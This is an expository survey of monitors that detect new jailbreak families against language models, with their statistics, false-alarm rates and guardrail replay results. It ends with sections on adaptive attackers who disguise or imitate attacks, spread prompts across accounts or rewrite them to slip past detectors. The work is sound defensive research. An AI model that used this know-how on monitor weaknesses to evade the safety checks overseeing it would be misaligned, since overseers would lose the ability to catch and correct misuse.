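| 5 from A, 5 from B | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 | Yes |
| 4 from A, 6 from B | 3.04 | 2.26 | 2.26 | No |
| 5 from A, 5 from C | 2.30 | 3.80 | 2.30 | No |
| 4 from A, 6 from C | 2.62 | 3.64 | 2.62 | Yes |
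| 10 from C | 3.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Yes |

When the attacker switches from A to B, the minimum rises above the threshold only once, when the window contains five prompts from each source and neither source fits it. It falls back below the threshold at the next prompt, so Persist-3 does not raise an alarm. When the attacker switches from A to C, the minimum rises above the threshold at the sixth new prompt and stays there, so Persist-3 raises an alarm at the eighth.

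Real p-values vary from prompt to prompt, so some switches between known sources cause three crossings in a row. In the tests on short streams, 507 of 10,640 such switches led to an alarm, always within eleven prompts of the switch. This fits the design, since three overlapping windows of ten cover only twelve prompts, so the old source cannot affect the decision from the twelfth new prompt onward.

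Taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging would avoid these alarms, because each prompt in the mixed window fits A or B. But it would also accept a new source if half its prompts resembled A and the other half resembled B. With the same calibration, Qian and colleagues detected 45.2% of switches to an unseen source by averaging first and 40.0% by taking the minimum first.

### How the rule differs from CADE's

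CADE, the malware detector by Yang and colleagues, also scores a sample against every known family and compares the lowest score with a threshold. The main difference is that CADE judges each sample by itself. At a threshold of 2.386, a rule for single prompts would reject any prompt whose p-values were all below about 0.09, which would happen by chance for up to 9% of prompts from a known source. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the average score over ten prompts from the same source reaches 2.386 only about 0.05% of the time.

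Because Persist-3 averages over a stretch of the stream, its alarm does not show which prompts in that stretch are new. CADE gives an analyst a ranked list of individual samples, and it can flag the only sample of a new family. Persist-3 would rarely raise an alarm for one strange prompt among nine familiar ones.

CADE computes distances using a network trained to separate families, while Persist-3 computes them from the activations of an unchanged language model, adjusting only for each source's spread. That adjustment and the p-values seem to matter. When Qian and colleagues used raw Mahalanobis distances instead of p-values, none of the more than 1,100 thresholds they tried kept false alarms within the limits. They did not test whether contrastive training like CADE's would move unseen sources farther from the known ones.

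### The nearest known source limits detection

Qian and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of detection. Let Δ be the margin, meaning the amount by which the new source's average evidence exceeds the threshold, measured against whichever known source has the smallest such amount. Let W be the window length, L the number of consecutive crossings required, K the number of known sources, and b = log(n + 1) the largest evidence a single prompt can give. Once the last W + L − 1 prompts all come from the new source,

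probability of an alarm ≥ 1 − L × K × exp(−2WΔ²/b²)

Solving for W gives the window that guarantees a miss rate of at most η:

W ≥ b²/(2Δ²) × log(LK/η)

With 99 calibration prompts per source, b is log 100, or about 4.61. For ten known sources, three crossings, a miss rate of 5% and a margin of 1, the bound requires 10.6 × log 600, or about 68 prompts. Halving the margin to 0.5 quadruples the requirement to about 271 prompts.

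Being far from most of the known sources does not help a new source get detected if it is close to one of them. Suppose a new source has a margin of 2 against nine known sources but only 0.5 against the tenth. With a window of 68, a slightly sharper version of the bound, which treats each source separately, guarantees detection only about 40% of the time. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the tenth source.

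If the margin is negative, a longer window makes a new source harder to detect, because the average evidence against the nearest known source settles below the threshold and crosses it by chance less often. In the extreme case, a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, and Qian and colleagues prove that no detector using only those p-values can tell the two apart. This can happen even when the activations differ, if they differ only in directions that PCA discarded.

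The bound shows what makes detection hard, but it is too loose to predict how often Persist-3 succeeds. With the numbers above and the actual window of ten, it guarantees nothing at a margin of 1. Even at a margin of about 2.2, the largest possible with a threshold of 2.386, it guarantees detection only 71% of the time. In the experiments, longer windows did not clearly improve detection. On short streams, Persist-3 detected 52% of switches to an unseen source with a window of three, 57% with five and 47% with ten, although only the window of ten caused no alarms on single-source streams.

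### How often did the monitors detect an unseen source?

The experiments used eleven attack methods and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Qian and colleagues withheld one method at a time and repeated each combination with five random splits of the data, which gave 330 completed runs. In the main comparison, each stream had 1,000 prompts, and any switch came at prompt 501.

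They compared Persist-3 with detectors that accumulate evidence over the whole stream. The main one, SR-DKW, takes each prompt's largest p-value over the known sources and adds a safety correction for the limited number of calibration prompts. It then updates a running total R:

new R = (1 + old R) × [1 + λ(1 − 2p)]

where p is the corrected p-value and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the total reacts. Suppose λ is 0.5 and every prompt has a corrected p-value of 0.4. Each step then multiplies by 1.1, and the total reaches about 18 after ten prompts and 181 after thirty. With 99 calibration prompts and ten sources, the correction is about 0.17, so the original p-values are about 0.23. They give evidence of roughly 1.5 per prompt, which would never reach Persist-3's threshold however long the stream continued. SR-RAW is the same method without the correction.

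| Detector | Single-source streams with an alarm | Switches between known sources with an alarm | Switches to an unseen source detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% | 45.8% |
| SR-DKW | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% | 64.8% |
| SR-RAW | 8 of 1,835 | 0% | 72.0% |

Limiting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate from 64.8% to 37.7%, so long memory accounts for much of its advantage. But long memory also makes a detector harder to calibrate. In a separate test with fixed thresholds, Qian and colleagues lengthened single-source streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 0.05% to 1% for Persist-3, and from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW. Neither detector has a guarantee that covers a stream of unlimited length. Saha and Ramdas's method does limit false alarms over time. With a threshold of 10,000, for example, the probability of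 a false alarm within the first 1,000 prompts is at most 10%, as long as the starting distribution doesn't change.

Requiring three crossings before raising an alarm improved detection. A single crossing often happens by chance, so a detector that acts on one needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms down. After recalibration on short streams, Persist-3's detection rate was 21% with one required crossing, 43% with two, 47% with three and 52% with four.

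Detection depended heavily on which method was withheld. Across the eleven methods, estimated margin and detection rate had a correlation of 0.98. This agrees with the theory, but a strong correlation is not surprising because the margin and the alarms both come from the same p-values. A defender also cannot calculate the margin of an attack that nobody has collected yet.

Some of the misses may be correct if families are defined by technique. GCG and ADC both optimize a string of characters, and PAIR and TAP both use a language model to rewrite requests repeatedly. Withholding one member of either pair leaves a very similar attack among the known sources, so a monitor would be right not to flag the withheld one as new. The Human Jailbreaks source comes from *Do Anything Now*, a collection of prompts that people shared online, and covers many techniques, so it probably fits many unfamiliar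 prompts too. Because the sources don't correspond neatly to families, the 45.8% is only a rough guide to how often Persist-3 would detect a new family.

Qian and colleagues also call the original evaluation exploratory, because they designed it after seeing earlier results on unseen sources. They fixed the procedure before running a second evaluation on new splits of the same data. The detection rate on short streams was 47% in the first evaluation and 41% in the second, and 10 of 2,425 single-source streams (0.4%) caused a false alarm. Nobody has repeated the test on newly collected attacks.

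### Adding a monitor to a guardrail

Qian and colleagues then estimated how much harm an alarm could prevent. They left a guardrail unchanged and added a monitor that, after its first alarm, sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. They tested this separately with two guardrails, MTK, Zhang and colleagues' detector that tracks a prompt's path through the model's layers, and Prompt Guard 2, Meta's prompt classifier. The test replayed stored streams against Llama 2 only, with ten of the eleven methods as the unseen source. Of the 29,200 prompts in these streams, 1,729 had originally drawn a harmful response.

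| System | Successful attacks blocked | Extra prompts sent for review | Extra successful attacks blocked per 100 extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | – | – |
| MTK and Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| MTK and SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 and Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 and SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

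The share of successful attacks that were blocked rose by 7 to 10 percentage points with the monitors. Adding a second reason to block prompts can't unblock any, so the share could not have fallen. Qian and colleagues point this out and say that the test doesn't show whether a monitor of sources is more useful than any other trigger that fires equally often.

A rough calculation suggests that, at least for blocking attacks, the monitors may not choose prompts for review better than random selection would. MTK alone missed 1,047 of the successful attacks. If it flagged about 62% of prompts here, as it did in streams that switched between known sources, it let through about 11,000 prompts, of which about 9.5% were successful attacks. Reviewing those prompts at random would therefore block about 9.5 attacks per 100 reviews, more than either monitor did. The same estimate for Prompt Guard 2 is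 6.1 per 100, again slightly better than the monitors. One possible reason is that the sources easiest to recognize as new are not the ones whose attacks succeed most often.

The researchers tried one alternative trigger, which averaged the guardrail's risk scores over ten prompts and also required three crossings. It blocked no additional successful attacks. But they calibrated it more strictly, limiting alarms to 5% of validation streams that switched between known sources, while Persist-3 raised alarms on 10.3% of them. The replay also assumes that review always prevents the harmful response and that attackers do not react to it.

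None of this counts against a monitor meant to alert analysts to new kinds of attack. For such a monitor, the detection and false alarm rates matter more than the number of attacks blocked, and both rates depend on whether real traffic resembles the streams in the experiments.

### A stream that contains only attacks

The experiments use only attack prompts, so Persist-3 would probably treat harmless traffic as an unseen source. Adding harmless prompts as another known source would not let it handle a mixture of harmless prompts and familiar attacks, because it requires a single source to fit the whole window.

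If a defender uses a guardrail to pick out the attacks that go to the monitor, the monitor will never receive the new attacks that the guardrail misses, which are the ones the defender most needs to learn about. The self-trained detector of Piet and colleagues, for instance, would have passed only about one in ten of the AutoDAN and GCG prompts to the monitor. The replay avoided this problem by giving the monitor every prompt, which was possible only because the researchers already knew that all of them were attacks.

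### Stable segments and independent prompts

The theory also assumes that an attacker stays with one source for a while and that the prompts within such a segment are independent. Qian and colleagues tested faster switching by alternating segments from an unseen source with segments from known ones. Persist-3 detected 45% of the unseen segments when each lasted twelve prompts, but only 8% when each lasted three. It still raised an alarm during at least one unseen segment in 61% of the streams with three-prompt segments.

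Fast switching between known sources causes false alarms. Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 2.7% of streams that switched every 40 prompts, 21% of those that switched every 12, and 61% of those that switched every 5. A stream could therefore look new simply because it mixes several familiar attacks.

It is also doubtful that the prompts are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that monitoring may need to model how each interaction depends on earlier ones. A person whose jailbreak fails will often change a few words and try again. If somebody sends twelve near-copies of a prompt from a known source, and the first has p-values below 0.09 for every source, the others will too, and Persist-3 will raise an alarm. Up to about 9% of such runs could cause a false alarm, compared with the 0.05% expected from independent prompts.

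Varied traffic has caused similar trouble for a simpler monitor. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared a safety classifier's recent scores with a fixed reference set. False alarms became 5.4 times as common on varied production traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. That monitor is designed to detect any change in the scores, so the figure does not apply to Persist-3, but both monitors can have misleading thresholds if their calibration traffic is less varied than real traffic.

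### One attacker per stream

The model describes an attacker who switches sources, but a provider receives prompts from many people at once. If the provider combines the prompts into one stream, different sources alternate constantly, which the theory does not cover. If it keeps a separate stream for each account, an alarm is unlikely until an account has sent several prompts from the new source. In the short-stream tests, successful detections took about nine prompts on average.

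New jailbreaks may not arrive that way. Piet and colleagues describe how somebody discovers an exploit and shares it, and many others then adopt it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that jailbreak prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. If 500 people each try a new exploit twice, there are 1,000 prompts to learn from, but no account has enough to trigger Persist-3.

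Accounts also don't reliably identify who is behind an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customer requests. The network was used to collect a model's outputs for training other models, not to jailbreak it, but the same arrangement would spread a new jailbreak across thousands of short streams. A provider could group prompts by similarity instead of by account, but the grouping would have to put prompts with the same exploit together before the monitor could test whether that exploit was new. It would also change which prompts end up in a window, so the provider would have to recalibrate the thresholds on streams grouped in the same way.

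## How many flags would be false, and what can be done with a true one?

Most flags would probably be false, because attacks from a new family are very rare among ordinary prompts. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and 10 of those come from an unseen family. A detector catches 65% of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other prompts. Then

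true flags = 0.65 × 10 = 6.5

false flags = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

precision = 6.5 / 1,006.5 ≈ 0.65%

An analyst would have to read about 155 flagged prompts for each one that came from the new family. Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to about 6%. Half the flags would be true only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than six or seven prompts in a million.

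Both of the assumed rates are optimistic. *Beyond AUROC* tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts. Averaged over twelve attack families, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on any of four language models. The detectors only had to recognize attacks, not determine whether they were new.

Newer monitors catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on over a million labeled pieces of AI agents' transcripts. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful pieces at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. At those rates, the million prompts would produce 93 true flags for attacks of any kind and about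 50,000 false ones.

### Ordinary users write unfamiliar prompts too

A threshold set on curated collections of harmless prompts can be far too low, because these collections contain much less variety than real use, where people paste in error messages, invent games, switch languages and ask about yesterday's events. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK, the detector that tracks a prompt's path through the layers, then flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model.

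Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but MTK then missed nearly all attacks from some families. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of attacks by SAA, which adds an optimized suffix, although its AUROC for them was 0.918.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in JailDAM, a detector trained only on benign inputs. Adding unfamiliar harmless inputs to the test, such as questions about medical images, lowered its precision from 0.95 to 0.57. Recall barely changed, so the detector still caught the attacks but also flagged many of the unfamiliar harmless inputs. AUROC, which unlike precision does not depend on the ratio of attacks to harmless inputs, fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

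Their remedy is to measure distance from known malicious inputs as well as from benign ones. They choose a layer of the target model where the two kinds separate well, and train a small network to compress its activations to 256 numbers and push the two kinds apart. The score is then

score = distance to benign examples − distance to malicious examples

One version, KCD, uses the distance to the 50th nearest example of each kind. The other, MCD, uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest benign and malicious datasets. Suppose an odd but harmless prompt lies 8 units from the benign examples and 12 from the malicious ones. A detector that flags anything more than 5 units from the benign examples would flag it, but its contrastive score is 8 − 12 = −4, which suggests it is harmless. A jailbreak 8 units from the benign examples and 3 from the malicious ones scores 8 − 3 = 5.

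The table shows results on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, including a type of attack withheld from training. KCD and MCD use the activations of the vision-language model LLaVA.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 70.6% | 27.1% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM with a contrastive score | 93.4% | 24.4% | 0.915 |
| KCD | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.977 |
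| MCD | 97.2% | 15.2% | 0.986 |

The contrastive score clearly helps, but flagging 10% of harmless inputs would still mean 100,000 false flags per million of them. Hua and colleagues chose thresholds that suited their balanced test. They expect that a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate below 1%, would still catch most attacks because the AUROC is high. They did not report testing this, and the SAA result is a reason to doubt it.

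The remedy can also make new families harder to find. A new jailbreak that lies 8 units from the benign examples and 12 from the malicious ones scores −4, the same as the odd harmless prompt, so the detector lets it through. Hua and colleagues observed a related failure with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Both versions missed these attacks without training examples, but improved dramatically after training on five to ten. The attacks begin with requests that seem harmless, so they may have landed close to the benign examples instead of far from everything.

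### When normal behavior changes

Even a threshold set on real traffic can become outdated. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in network-intrusion detection and other security systems that train only on normal data. In one long-running collection of network traffic, the protocol UDP accounted for about 1% of connections from 2006 to 2010, less than 0.2% from 2011 to 2013, and more than 85% in 2014 and 2015. A detector trained on the early years would score much of the later traffic as unusual, whether or not there was an attack.

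The researchers also monitored the logs of devices that control a power grid in China. The table shows weekly false alarms on three devices. The last column shows the result when they updated the detector in week 9.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

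The causes were ordinary. The number of users and the use of file transfers had changed on device B, and a system update had changed the order in which device C started its services. A chatbot provider could plausibly cause a similar jump by adding file uploads or launching in another country.

The update began with a statistical test of whether the detector's outputs had changed. The system then selected a small set of new log entries that accounted for most of the change, and an analyst labeled them. The analyst is needed because a detector trained only on old habits flags both new habits and real attacks as abnormal. Labeling and explaining about 200 entries from one device took half an hour. But Han and colleagues did not know which entries were real attacks, so the deployment does not show whether the updated detector missed more attacks than before.

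### Testing a batch of prompts

A provider can also test many prompts together. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares a model's activations on a batch of incoming prompts with its activations on an attack-free reference set. The two-sample test checks whether the two sets of activations differ more than chance would explain.

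*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. It fits a function to the log of the ratio of the new data's density to the reference data's. The function is built from a few bell-shaped bumps, which compete and so end up in different regions where the two datasets differ. The test statistic measures how much better this function explains the new data than the reference distribution does. To calibrate it, the researchers repeat the procedure on many anomaly-free datasets. If 3 of 1,000 such datasets get a statistic at least as high as the new data's, the p-value is about 0.003.

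Testing a batch of prompts together can reveal attacks that a detector for single prompts would have little basis to flag. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary prompts land in a certain region of the representation. A batch of 10,000 would have about 10 there, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 20 prompts with a new exploit also land there, the total is about 30, and a count that high would occur by chance in about one batch in four million. A test that searches many regions needs stronger evidence, and the calibration accounts for this.

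The batch test, however, does not show which 20 of the 30 are attacks. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which looks for attempts to copy a model through its API, also flags whole batches rather than individual queries. The ICML test reports which features of the activations differ in the batch, which should narrow the search. But on a collection of jailbreaks, these features formed two groups, one for prompts with elaborate scaffolding and one for direct requests. Both groups also appeared in benign data, so having one of these features does not prove that a prompt is malicious.

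The ten attacks in the original example would probably go unnoticed, because in a batch of a million the region would normally contain 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. They would stand out only if they arrived close together or landed in a much emptier region.

Unlike Persist-3, the batch test is meant for traffic in which harmless prompts greatly outnumber attacks. But its reference set contains no attacks, so a wave of familiar jailbreaks can raise the same alarm as a new family. A harmless trend could also raise it.

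### Reviewing and grouping flags

A reviewer has to decide whether each flagged prompt is an attack and, if so, whether its technique is missing from the training data. The reviewer can assess similar flags together. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests the system has already refused, and treats high similarity among them as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. If the six or seven true flags in the example use nearly the same text while the false ones have little in common, the new family may be one of the largest groups in the queue.

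Grouping can also mislead. Prompts that use the same exploit with different payloads may end up in different groups. Harmless prompts also form groups, such as when an app sends the same template for thousands of users. Using groups to decide what to read first is therefore safer than labeling them automatically.

### Learning a new malware family from a few samples

Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón combined grouping and updating in one malware system, *FARM* (2026). It uses their earlier triplet autoencoder, with a separate threshold for each cluster within a family. A sample outside every threshold goes into a buffer. When at least ten buffered samples form a dense cluster, the system stores their average as a prototype of a new family and assigns later samples to the nearest prototype. After collecting 100 samples of the new family, it retrains the whole network.

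FARM was trained on eight Windows malware families and tested on eight others, with 500 samples from each. It flagged 84% of samples from the unseen families. Once it had prototypes, its average F1 on those families was 0.85, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.77. Retraining raised the F1 to 0.94.

FARM initially flagged only 20% of samples from the family vobfus, probably because vobfus often installs two of the known families, fareit and zbot, and resembles them. The prototype gave an F1 of about 0.6, and retraining raised it to 0.99. A few flagged samples can therefore be enough to start learning a family that the detector mostly misses.

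FARM also flagged 32% of newer samples from the families it already knew. These would make up most of the queue if variants of old families greatly outnumbered new families, as they probably do in practice. The researchers introduced only one new family at a time and included no harmless programs. In the chatbot example, the system would have to screen about 1.5 million prompts before the buffer held ten true flags, and by then the buffer would also hold about 1,500 false ones. The first dense cluster could easily consist of harmless prompts.

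### Learning a new jailbreak from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rapid Response* that a guardrail can learn a lot from a single jailbreak. They used six attack strategies, including requests written in code and conversations that gradually become more harmful. For each strategy, they gave a language model one observed jailbreak and had it try to write 1,000 similar prompts for other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a guardrail, Llama Guard 2, on these prompts and on harmless ones.

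With one example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the guardrail trained only on copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of generated variants.

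Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but this was probably easier to achieve because the training and test prompts both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards from the model's responses. Their result therefore shows how useful a true flag is, but not how to find one among a thousand false flags.

Piet and colleagues later tried self-training because they considered weekly human labeling too expensive at scale. *Beyond AUROC* tested how adding examples of one attack affects detection of other families. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts, then reset the threshold to a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the share of attacks caught before and after.

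| Target model | SAA before | SAA after | Other eleven families before | Other eleven families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On three models, the update closed the gap but made detection modestly worse for the other families. On Mistral, it made detection worse for SAA and much worse for everything else. Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary malicious ones did far less damage on Mistral, so the loss of the old examples doesn't explain most of the drop. A fine-tuned guardrail may behave differently from MTK, but a defender should retest every known family after an update.

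### Which uses tolerate false flags?

Low precision is acceptable in a review queue because a false flag only takes up a reviewer's time. At two minutes per prompt, reading 155 flags takes about five hours. That may be worthwhile to find the first example of a new family, especially if one example is enough to update a guardrail. The provider does not have to read every flag. If a service received a billion prompts in the same proportions, it would have about a million flags, but a random sample of a thousand would still include about six or seven true ones.

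Automatic blocking is a poor use of the same flags, because it would refuse about 154 harmless prompts for every new attack it stopped. Automatic retraining is also risky, because if the system labeled all the flagged prompts as attacks, the guardrail would learn mainly to refuse unusual but harmless requests.

A slower second check could remove most of the false flags. If it confirmed 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about six true flags and ten false ones would remain, a precision of 37%. Active Monitoring, which tests whether an exploit also works for other harmful requests, could be this second check. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic.

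Review may come too late if a single response could cause serious harm, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases. A provider could instead block flagged prompts only on a few dangerous topics. If 1,000 of the million prompts concerned such topics, including all ten new attacks, the same detection and false positive rates would give 6.5 true flags and about one false one, a precision of 87%. In practice, the false positive rate would probably be higher than 0.1%, because harmless questions about a dangerous topic look more like attacks than ordinary prompts do.

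## What changes when the attacker adapts to the detector?

An adaptive attacker can search for inputs that the detector accepts, so a catch rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade it may no longer hold. Distance-based rules can still catch new families, but they are not guaranteed to catch one deliberately made to look familiar.

### Accidental novelty, disguise and imitation

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, draw on earlier work to separate two causes of drift: the arrival of unseen families, and changes such as packing in families that already exist. Once the attacker's aims matter too, there are three situations:

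- **Accidental novelty:** a new family whose author paid no attention to the detector.
- **Disguise:** an old family that somebody has changed to look harmless.
- **Imitation:** a new family that somebody has shaped to resemble a known family or ordinary traffic.

Suppose the earlier two-dimensional example also has a benign class centered at (10,10), and the detector accepts anything within 3 units of a center. An accidentally new family at (20,5) is about 11 units from the nearest center, so the detector rejects it. If a member of the second family, whose center is (10,0), is disguised so that it moves to (10,5), it is 5 units from both its own family and the benign class, and the detector rejects it too. The label "unseen family" is wrong, but the alarm is still useful. If the disguised sample moves as far as (10,8), the detector accepts it as benign. If the attacker can move the new family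 from (20,5) to (11,1), the detector assigns it to the second family.

A distance rule can catch a new family that isn't trying to evade detection, if the representation separates that family from the known ones. It can also catch an incomplete disguise. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that heavier disguise sometimes made malware easier for CADE to catch, because it gave the samples feature values unlike any in the training data. This did not hold for every detector. One version of Transcendent measured how far a sample was from the boundary between malware and benign programs, so it could score a strange sample far out on the benign side as typical.

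Some disguises are easier to detect in a group of samples than in a single one. For six malware families, Jurečková and Jureček took variants that had fooled a standard classifier. They learned one set of rules from the original samples and another from the variants, then measured how often the two sets disagreed. This detected the change with 92% accuracy. But the method needs samples already assigned to the right family, and a successful disguise prevents that assignment.

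No threshold can catch a perfect imitation, because the imitation gets the same scores as the inputs it copies. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* proves this for its own p-values. But an imitation only has to match those inputs in the representation the detector uses, so it may stand out in another one.

### What the attacker has to preserve

How much an attacker can change a sample depends on what the sample must still do. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalized these limits. A classifier takes a vector of features as input, but an attacker has to produce a working program. Many vectors correspond to no working program, and changing one feature of a program often changes others as a side effect.

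They describe four constraints on the attacker. The last column of the table extends them to jailbreaks.

| Constraint | Malware | Jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Those that the file format and the code allow | Almost any text |
| Preserved meaning | The program must still do its harmful work | The target model must still answer the harmful request |
| Plausibility | The program should look ordinary to an analyst | The prompt should look ordinary to a reviewer |
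| Robustness to preprocessing | The change must survive steps such as removing unused code | The change must survive steps such as correcting spelling |

Because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved meaning through a set of tests. A program z and its altered version z′ count as equivalent if

result of test τ on z = result of test τ on z′, for every test τ in the set

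For malware, these constraints can be tight. Yang, Lie and Papernot treated only 17 of the 2,381 features in the BODMAS collection as safe to change. But Pierazzi and colleagues could still produce working Android apps that evaded a leading classifier, taking a few minutes per app.

The equivalent test for a jailbreak is much looser and easier to run. The new prompt only has to get the model to answer the harmful request, so it can differ from the old one in meaning and use a different exploit. A language model can do the rewriting, and the attacker can check whether the result works with one query.

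Most of the students' attacks on Minerva failed even without a separate detector, though, and rewriting a prompt to evade one can break an exploit that depends on exact wording. An adaptive attacker's prompt must both pass the detector and overcome the model's safety training. Fewer prompts can do both if the detector tests whether the exploit works, as Active Monitoring does.

### What the provider has on its side

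Somebody who attacks a hosted model has to send prompts to the provider, which can compare them with one another. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker who finds a single error can repeat it forever if the classifier judges each input separately, but that a thousand copies of that input form a suspicious cluster, even if each one looks normal.

Their method first trains an ordinary classifier. The attacker, who may know everything about it, then chooses any test inputs at all. Before giving its answers, the method examines all the test inputs without their labels. It looks for alternative classifiers that agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. With high probability,

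share of ordinary inputs rejected + share of test inputs misclassified ≤ ε

where ε shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Here n is the number of training examples (and of test inputs), and d measures how complicated the classifiers can be. Four times as much data halves the bound.

Jailbreak detection only partly meets the method's assumptions. The method requires the correct label of an input to stay the same over time, which is reasonable for "attack" and "harmless" if the provider's policy doesn't change. It also needs n to be much larger than d, which can be in the billions for a guardrail built on a language model. The guarantee for "ordinary inputs" covers only inputs like those in training, so if a new product feature changes 30% of the traffic, a method that used to reject 1% could reject up to 31% without violating the guarantee. The method also has to wait for a batch of inputs,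 so the model may answer an attack before the method can reject it.

A provider can also link accounts that send similar prompts, although the proxy network that Anthropic described shows how widely an attacker can spread those prompts across accounts. If an attacker first tries prompts on an open-weight model, the provider sees none of those attempts, and jailbreaks sometimes transfer between models.

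Keeping the detector private denies attackers an easy way to check whether their attacks will be detected. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools. Attackers learn less from a provider's private detector, but they still learn something from each blocked prompt. They learn nothing from a flag that only puts a prompt in a review queue, which is another reason to use flags for new families that way. Secrecy gives only partial protection, however. Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that the attacker had a tenth of the training data and no access to the detector or classifier, and more than 70% of the altered malware still passed the classifier when no drift detector was present.

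### Is it easier to detect an altered input than to classify it?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejecting a suspicious input is closer in difficulty to working out its correct label than it seems.

Call a detector robust at distance ε around an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never has to reject and is correct for every altered version within ε/2. Given an altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

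1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of x′.

The search always finds something, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The label is correct because x′ cannot be far from x:

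d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to distance ε, so any label it gives within that distance is correct. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε.

The proof does not provide a practical classifier, because the search would usually take far too long to run. But the search needs no extra training data, and Tramèr knows of no way to make classifiers more robust just by giving them more computing time. A claim of very robust detection should therefore meet the same skepticism as a claim of a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr examined 14 published image detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. For one detector, the claimed accuracy was 75% against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45,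 where the best known classifier managed 30%. The claimed results were this high mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

Outlier detectors can score far lower when the attacker adapts to them. *RODEO* (2025), which proposes a more robust outlier detector for images, reports that an earlier method scored 86.5% on ordinary tests and 0.3% on adversarial ones.

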